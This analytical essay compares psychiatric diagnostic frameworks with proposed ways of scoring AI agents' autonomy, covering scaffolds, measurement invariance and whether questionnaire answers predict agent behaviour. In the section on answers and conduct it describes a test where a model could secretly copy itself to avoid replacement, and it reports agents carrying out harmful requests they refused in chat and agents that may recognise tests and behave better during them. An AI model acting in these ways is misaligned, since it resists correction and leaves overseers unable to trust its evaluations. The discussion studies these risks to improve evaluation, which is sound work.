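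Other critics would change the plan more fundamentally. A July commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) repeats the argument that genetics, the course of an illness and biological markers should count alongside symptoms. The four-domain plan allows clinicians to record biological findings next to a diagnosis, but this does not test whether the diagnosis is sound. In October, *Is It Time to Rethink Psychiatry's Diagnostic Bible?* (Sears, 2026) reported on an editorial that opposes adding more categories and markers and calls for diagnosis to centre on personal experience, relationships and social context. The committee still has time to respond, since it describes its model as "not intended to be a final product" (quoted in Psychiatric Times, 2026).

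### Is the category computed from the dimensions or placed beside them?

All these systems include both categories and dimensions, but they connect them differently.

| System | Category | Relation to the dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| AMPD | Six named disorders | Computed from ratings of impairment and traits |
| ICD-11 | Personality disorder | A cut-off on the severity scale |
| ICD-11 | Borderline pattern | Placed beside severity and traits, with its own list of features |
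| Plan for the next DSM | Diagnoses | Placed beside transdiagnostic features, with their own criteria |

A computed category follows entirely from the ratings and the rule, so it adds no information and can't contradict the dimensions. Anyone with the ratings can check the category, and if a committee changes the rule, researchers can reclassify old patients without interviewing them again.

The disadvantage of a rule is that it can miss what an experienced person would notice. Clark and colleagues assessed impairment using both interviewers' overall judgements and a rule requiring at least moderate impairment in two of four areas. The interviewers judged 48.3% of the participants to be impaired, but only 38.1% met the rule. The rule alone would have left out more than 60 people whom the interviewers judged impaired, while only five people met the rule without being judged impaired. The study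 doesn't show which method was right, and the researchers accepted either.

A category placed beside the dimensions can add information that they lack, as a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder does beside an anxiety score. But when a category overlaps with a dimension, a reader may not know how to combine them. For example, if a patient's record includes the borderline pattern but no qualifier for negative affectivity, the clinician may have seen something unusual or skipped an optional step.

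A category that is shorthand for a range of dimension scores should therefore be computed from those scores, so that the two can't contradict each other. A category that rests on separate evidence, such as a past episode of mania or a trial of a particular treatment, should be recorded alongside the scores.

### An AMPD-style record for an AI system

An invented example shows how this might work for AI. A hotel chain uses an AI system to buy supplies. The system checks stock every night, compares suppliers, negotiates by email and places orders of up to €5,000 without approval. A manager decides on larger orders.

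The record has three parts. The first is an overall level, which describes how independently the system works in its current use:

| Overall level | How the system works |
|---|---|
| 0 | Takes one step at a time, when someone asks |
| 1 | Completes short tasks, and a person checks every result |
| 2 | Pursues a goal for hours, and a person checks every consequential action |
| 3 | Pursues goals for days or weeks, and a person checks only exceptions |
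| 4 | Pursues goals indefinitely, and nobody routinely checks |

The second part is an agentic profile on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scales, which run from 0 to 5. The third is a named type. Suppose a standards body defines an "unattended operator" as a system with an overall level of at least 3, an autonomy score of at least 3, and a score of at least 3 on at least one other dimension. The table applies this rule to the purchasing system and two other invented systems. One moves containers with a port crane. The other plans laboratory experiments, each of which a scientist must approve.

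| | Purchasing system | Port crane | Laboratory planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall level | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Efficacy | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Goal complexity | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Generality | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Type | Unattended operator | Unattended operator | None |

The hotel's managers can see from the overall level that most orders go out before anyone looks at them. They couldn't learn this from the profile, which describes what the system can do. If the managers began approving every order, the overall level would fall to 2 and the type would no longer apply, although the software and its profile would not change.

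The profile helps the managers decide what to check. A goal complexity of 4 means that the system balances several aims, such as price, freshness and storage space, so the managers should check how it trades them off. The system has an efficacy of 3 and affects the world mainly through suppliers, so a monthly spending limit would prevent much of the possible damage. A spending limit would not make the crane safer, because the crane needs an emergency stop and a barrier to keep people away.

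The type gives people a short name with a fixed meaning, though it adds no new facts because anyone can work it out from the other parts. An insurer could ask every customer for a list of unattended operators, and a government could count them. The published rule matters because a company that chose its own label might call an unattended operator a "purchasing assistant".

Systems of the same type can also differ widely. The purchasing system and the crane have the same type, but they share high scores only for autonomy and efficacy, and their efficacy scores describe different kinds of impact. Under this rule, two unattended operators may have nothing in common except a high overall level and high autonomy. The type also doesn't show how close a system is to the cutoffs. The purchasing system only just meets the requirements for overall level and autonomy, so a slightly stricter reviewer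 would give it no type, while the crane would keep its type even if its autonomy score fell by one.

A computed type can therefore be less reliable than the scores behind it. Suppose a second reviewer has an 80% chance of giving the purchasing system at least a 3 for overall level, and the same chance for autonomy. If these judgements are independent and the goal complexity score is not in doubt, the second reviewer's scores will produce the type only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8).

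The overall level may also overlap too much with autonomy, just as existing measures of impairment and traits in the AMPD overlap considerably. Clark and colleagues report that adding traits to impairment almost always improves predictions, but that adding impairment to traits has mixed results. Before adopting the AI record, a standards body should check whether the overall level helps to predict incidents once the four scores are known.

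The laboratory planner has no type, but its record still contains its scores. The AMPD likewise records impairment and traits for a patient who fits none of its six disorders, without forcing the patient into one of them. A regulator who kept only the types would know nothing about the planner, even though it scores higher on autonomy than the purchasing system and would become an unattended operator if the laboratory stopped approving each experiment.

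## Differences between scoring people and scoring AI systems

People and AI systems differ in several ways that could undermine the comparison with psychiatry. For example, the laboratory planner's type depends partly on who checks its work, but a patient's diagnosis doesn't normally depend on who checks the patient's work.

### What the score belongs to

A patient remains the same person even as symptoms come and go and behavior varies between home and work. A clinic that reassesses a patient after a year can expect the same body and most of the same memories. An AI agent is made up of parts, any of which a company can replace overnight. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists four: the model, a harness of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment in which the agent runs.

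Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that the profile of a single model "may vary hugely" with its environment and the tools around it. Their efficacy scale makes this variation unavoidable. A model that suggests thermostat settings to a hospital's caretaker might score 2, but the same model could score 4 if the hospital connected it directly to the boilers.

Users affect the result too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady, whereas one would expect jumps at each new release if the model alone determined autonomy. The length of a stretch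 is a rough measure, though, because a faster model finishes sooner.

It would help to know how much of an agent's score comes from the model and how much from its scaffold, meaning the tools, instructions and other software around the model. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, estimated this for success at coding tasks. They used item response theory, as the Epoch index does, but split an agent's ability into two terms:

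chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ*<sub>model</sub> + *θ*<sub>scaffold</sub> − *β*)</sup>)

Here *θ*<sub>model</sub> and *θ*<sub>scaffold</sub> are the abilities of the model and the scaffold, and *β* is the difficulty of the task. The table shows the results for two invented models, two invented scaffolds and a task of difficulty 1.

| | Good scaffold (0.5) | Poor scaffold (−1.0) |
|---|---|---|
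| Stronger model (2.0) | 82% | 50% |
| Weaker model (1.0) | 62% | 27% |

The weaker model in the good scaffold outperforms the stronger model in the poor one, so a buyer who knew only which model was stronger could choose the worse agent. Under the formula, moving from the poor scaffold to the good one multiplies either model's odds of success by about 4.5, so anyone who had tested three of the combinations could predict the fourth's success rate.

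Ge and colleagues tested this on real agents by hiding the results of some combinations of model and scaffold, where each model and each scaffold still appeared elsewhere in the data. On one benchmark, the formula gave a randomly chosen successful attempt a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one 93% of the time. A baseline that used only how often other agents had solved each task did so 85% of the time.

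This is good evidence that both the model and the scaffold matter, but weaker evidence that their abilities should be added together. In a related test, using the larger of the two abilities instead of their sum did almost as well (0.937 against 0.939, where 1 is perfect). Of the 72 scaffolds, 46 appeared only once, which makes their effect hard to separate from the model's. Ge and colleagues warn that the two terms may stop being independent as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

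The estimates varied far more across models than across scaffolds. Model abilities ranged from −5.0 for GPT-3.5 to 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while all but one of the scaffolds fell between −1.1 and 1.5. But the 15 best models were only about two points apart, so the choice of scaffold could easily change their order.

Success at coding is also different from agenticness. *Defining AI Agents* criticises most evaluations of autonomy for relying on capability benchmarks, which can't show how much an agent involves its user. *Separating Capability from Permission* scores capability and permission separately, and an agent's capability informs but doesn't determine how much autonomy an organisation allows it. Adding a model term to a scaffold term is probably the wrong formula for autonomy, because permission sets an upper limit. If the scaffold blocks every action until a person approves it, the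 agent has little autonomy however strongly the model tends to carry on alone.

The lessons from psychiatry still apply, but a cut-off has to be set for a model in a particular configuration, as in the proposed autonomy certificates. A shared factor could also come from the scaffolds, because connecting a model to a command line may raise its autonomy, efficacy and generality together. To find out, researchers would have to score the same model in several scaffolds. Psychologists can't run an equivalent experiment, because they can't put one person's mind into several bodies.

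### Test items that change their meaning

Comparing two groups' scores makes sense only if the test measures the same thing in the same way in both, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. *Diversity and the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP)* (Rodriguez-Seijas, Li and colleagues) gives the example of the questionnaire item "I have been arrested", a possible sign of antagonistic externalizing. American police watch Black people more closely than white people, so a Black person may be more likely to have an arrest record than an equally antagonistic white person.

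Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of answering yes reaches 50% at a trait level of 1 for Black respondents and 2 for white respondents. On the same kind of curve as above, a white respondent at level 1 would have a 27% chance of answering yes, compared with 50% for a Black respondent at the same level. The questionnaire would therefore make the Black respondent look more antagonistic. Rodriguez-Seijas and colleagues describe the item as a likely problem but do not measure the effect.

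Researchers test for invariance by making a factor model progressively stricter. They check that the same items belong to the same factors in both groups, then that the loadings are equal, and then that people at the same level of the factor give the same answers on average. The arrest item could have equal loadings in both groups and still fail the third check, in which case part of any difference between the groups' scores would reflect differences in policing.

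The evidence that psychiatric dimensions hold across populations is mixed. A World Health Organization study of 14 countries, including Brazil, India and Nigeria, found much the same internalizing and externalizing groups of disorders in each, though its only externalizing measure was alcohol use. Several studies support invariance across race, sexual orientation, age and sex. But every formal invariance study that Rodriguez-Seijas and colleagues found used American samples, and only one had appeared since HiTOP's launch in 2017.

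Better questions can sometimes fix biased scores. Some older questionnaires counted an interest in anal sex as a sign of sexual compulsion, which would overstate compulsion among gay men. The people writing HiTOP's questionnaire consulted a colleague who studies sexual minorities and tried to leave such questions out.

Counting how often users interrupt an agent, and treating few interruptions as a sign of autonomy, would create the same problem as the arrest item. In Anthropic's data, users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of its turns (single stretches of work), while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%, even though they gave it more freedom. The new users were mostly approving each action in advance, so they had less reason to step in. A low count can therefore reflect close supervision in one group and independence in another. Scoring agents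 under the same permissions would remove most of this problem.

Comparing AI systems with people is harder. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract picture puzzles, but people without scientific training do no better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Many language models have shown the opposite pattern, although the best now do well on both. For example, a person might score 95% on the puzzles and 25% on the science questions, while a model scores 30% and 80%. If one ability determined both scores, the person would need more of it than the model to do better on the puzzles, but less of it to do worse on the science questions. This is impossible however difficult each test is, so no single scale fits both results.

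Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest approximating goal complexity, one of the dimensions of agenticness, by the length of the plan a person would need for the same task. However, a model may quickly finish a job that takes a person a week and fail at one that takes a person a minute. The measure still gives some indication of what work a system could take over, but it is a doubtful guide to how hard the goals are for the system itself.

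Even a scale for AI systems alone may not last. Factor analysis misses any ability that doesn't vary across the sample. The ADeLe Team, which has developed a rival way of evaluating models, points out that this makes the results of factor analysis unstable for AI. For example, browser use can't appear as a factor while no model can operate a browser, or once every model can. Psychologists can rely on studies from decades ago because the structure of human abilities is stable enough, but the population of AI models changes every few months.

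The ADeLe Team defines 18 capabilities in advance and rates each task by how much of each it demands, so that a model's score doesn't depend on which other models are in the sample. The team chose the 18 by judgement, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel chose their four dimensions, but it did test its scales against results. For 15 models facing unfamiliar kinds of task, the scales ranked a success above a failure 73% to 85% of the time.

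Because invariance is lacking, the precedent cannot be used to rank people and AI systems on a common scale. The lesson about shared factors still applies, but only to the generation of models that researchers have tested.

### Answers and conduct

Personality psychologists get much of their data by asking people about themselves. Similarly, AI researchers often describe a situation to a language model, ask what it would do, and treat the answer as evidence of how safe it is. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such answers are a poor guide to how an agent built on the same model behaves.

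In one example, a developer is about to replace a model with a safer version. In the questionnaire, the model reads that the replacement will happen tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it would. A deployed agent would instead receive a cheerful email about the new version mixed in with colleagues' lunch plans, gossip about a rival company and a fire safety policy. It would have to pick out the email, work out what it implied and put together a plan from many small steps that nobody had offered as options. It would also get feedback as it went, and its scaffold would supply memory and prompt it to plan.

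The most relevant evidence directly compares how models behave in chats and as agents. In studies that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite, models that refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents. In another study, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chats but not in agentic tasks. They also cite a simple scaffold that raised one model's success rate at a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%, which shows that scaffolds can change a model's abilities but doesn't show that they change its inclinations. They call the evidence preliminary and the question open.

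Psychologists had a similar argument about people. In 1968 Walter Mischel pointed out that trait questionnaires seldom correlated above about 0.3 with what people did in a particular situation. The best reply was that a trait describes how someone behaves on average, so a single act is a poor test of it. If a questionnaire correlates at 0.3 with any one act, and the acts correlate at 0.2 with one another, then its correlation with the average of 20 acts is 0.3 × √20 / √(1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 0.61.

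Defenders of AI questionnaires can point out that most of the differences Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young list would count against personality tests too, since a person filling in a form also reads a short description, picks from fixed options and gets no feedback. Psychologists trust an extraversion questionnaire because the answers turned out to correlate with how people behave, even though filling it in is nothing like going to a party. On this view, the mismatch between a questionnaire and real work is a reason to check whether an AI system's answers correlate with its behavior, but it doesn't settle whether they do.

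I think this reply succeeds as far as it goes, but a model starts from a worse position than a person does.

A person who answers a questionnaire about how they behave at parties is the same person who goes to them, whereas a model that answers questions about its behavior as an agent lacks the tools and instructions the agent has. People have also had years to observe their own behavior at parties, while a model normally keeps no memory of earlier sessions.

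Whether chat test results are good enough also depends on their use. Suppose three models comply with 2%, 5% and 10% of harmful requests in a chat, and with 20%, 35% and 50% as agents. The chat test ranks them correctly, so a buyer could use it to choose the safest. But a regulator who allowed anything below 15% would pass all three on the chat results, and all three would exceed the limit when deployed as agents.

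Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest validating an assessment by training some models to have a known bad tendency, placing them in various scaffolds, and checking whether the assessment detects the tendency. They accept that questionnaires may already be valid for narrow risks in chats. A capable agent may still recognise a test and behave better during it, much as job applicants present themselves well on personality tests.

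To score agenticness, researchers can often run the agent or study its logs instead of asking the model about itself. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that connects a model to its tools, which avoids the cost and danger of running the agent. Code can show what an agent has permission to do, but not how often the model will do it. The three lessons still apply because they don't depend on self-report. But this difference means that AI researchers can't simply adopt self-report, personality psychology's cheapest method, and that factors found in chats, including the general alignment factor, may not hold for agents.

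### When a label changes what it describes

A diagnosis can change the people who receive it. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect. People learn how experts describe their kind and adjust how they behave or see themselves, which changes what the experts have to describe. His best-known example is multiple personality, which psychiatrists rarely diagnosed before the 1970s. As it became famous, more unhappy people showed its symptoms, and the typical number of personalities rose from two or three to more than a dozen, so clinicians came to expect large numbers. Some of the increase in diagnoses could also have come from clinicians noticing cases they had previously missed, and the increase alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

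The criteria experts write can also change how they themselves see a condition. *DSM Issues* (2014), by the psychiatrist who chaired DSM-5's scientific review committee, describes a "reification problem", in which the criteria are treated as if they were the disorder. The committees chose criteria that usefully indicate a disorder, but many other symptoms would have served. Psychiatrists nevertheless learn to ask mainly about the criteria, and research interviews and large surveys often record nothing else. The mistake is then hard to undo, because nobody can find better criteria in data that contain only the current ones.

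If regulators adopted the number of minutes an agent works without asking for help as a measure of autonomy, researchers might soon treat that number as autonomy itself and stop recording anything else. Keeping full logs would let later researchers try a different measure.

Looping works differently for AI because a system doesn't learn its autonomy level and rethink who it is in the same way as a patient, who may feel relieved or ashamed at a diagnosis. A weak direct loop is possible, since later models may train on text about earlier ones. The stronger loop would run through developers, who read the rules and design the next product. Developers who want to avoid extra duties have a reason to keep their products below the threshold, whereas patients who want treatment have a reason to meet the criteria.

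*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that powerful models can make effective agents at every level of autonomy, so a developer could lower a product's level without using a weaker model. Some ways of doing so would make the product safer and others would not:

| Change to a payment agent | Effect on its autonomy score | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks each payment and has time to do it | Falls | Falls |
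| A person must approve hundreds of payments an hour | Falls | Hardly changes if the person stops reading |
| The agent asks for approval unless the user turns this off | Falls if testers use the default setting | Depends on how many users turn it off |
| The agent stops every hour and a timer restarts it | Falls if the score counts uninterrupted work | Unchanged |
| Three agents with narrower jobs pass the work between them | Falls for each agent | Unchanged, or higher if errors spread |

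Some evidence supports the second and third rows. Anthropic says that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests for approval. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but its most experienced users turned this off in over 40% of sessions, so a tester who scored only the default would underestimate its autonomy in use. This doesn't suggest that Anthropic chose the default to avoid a rule, since asking first is a sensible setting for new users.

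An auditor could check the scores for signs that developers are avoiding a threshold. Suppose 20 products would normally score in a narrow band just below the threshold and 20 in an equally wide band just above it. If the auditor finds 34 below and 6 above, developers have probably designed products to stay under the threshold. The count alone can't show whether they did so by adding real checks or a timer.

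If developers redesign products to score just below a published cut-off, a gap could open in the data over several years. A taxometric study might then find two groups of systems, and readers might mistake a boundary created by the rule for a natural one. Published cut-offs therefore make the lesson about cut-offs more important for AI than for psychiatry. Even a regulator who based the cut-off on good incident data would have to collect new data after publishing it, because the redesigned products may be more dangerous than those that used to score just below it. Scoring the settings that customers use and keeping some test tasks secret would make such redesign harder.
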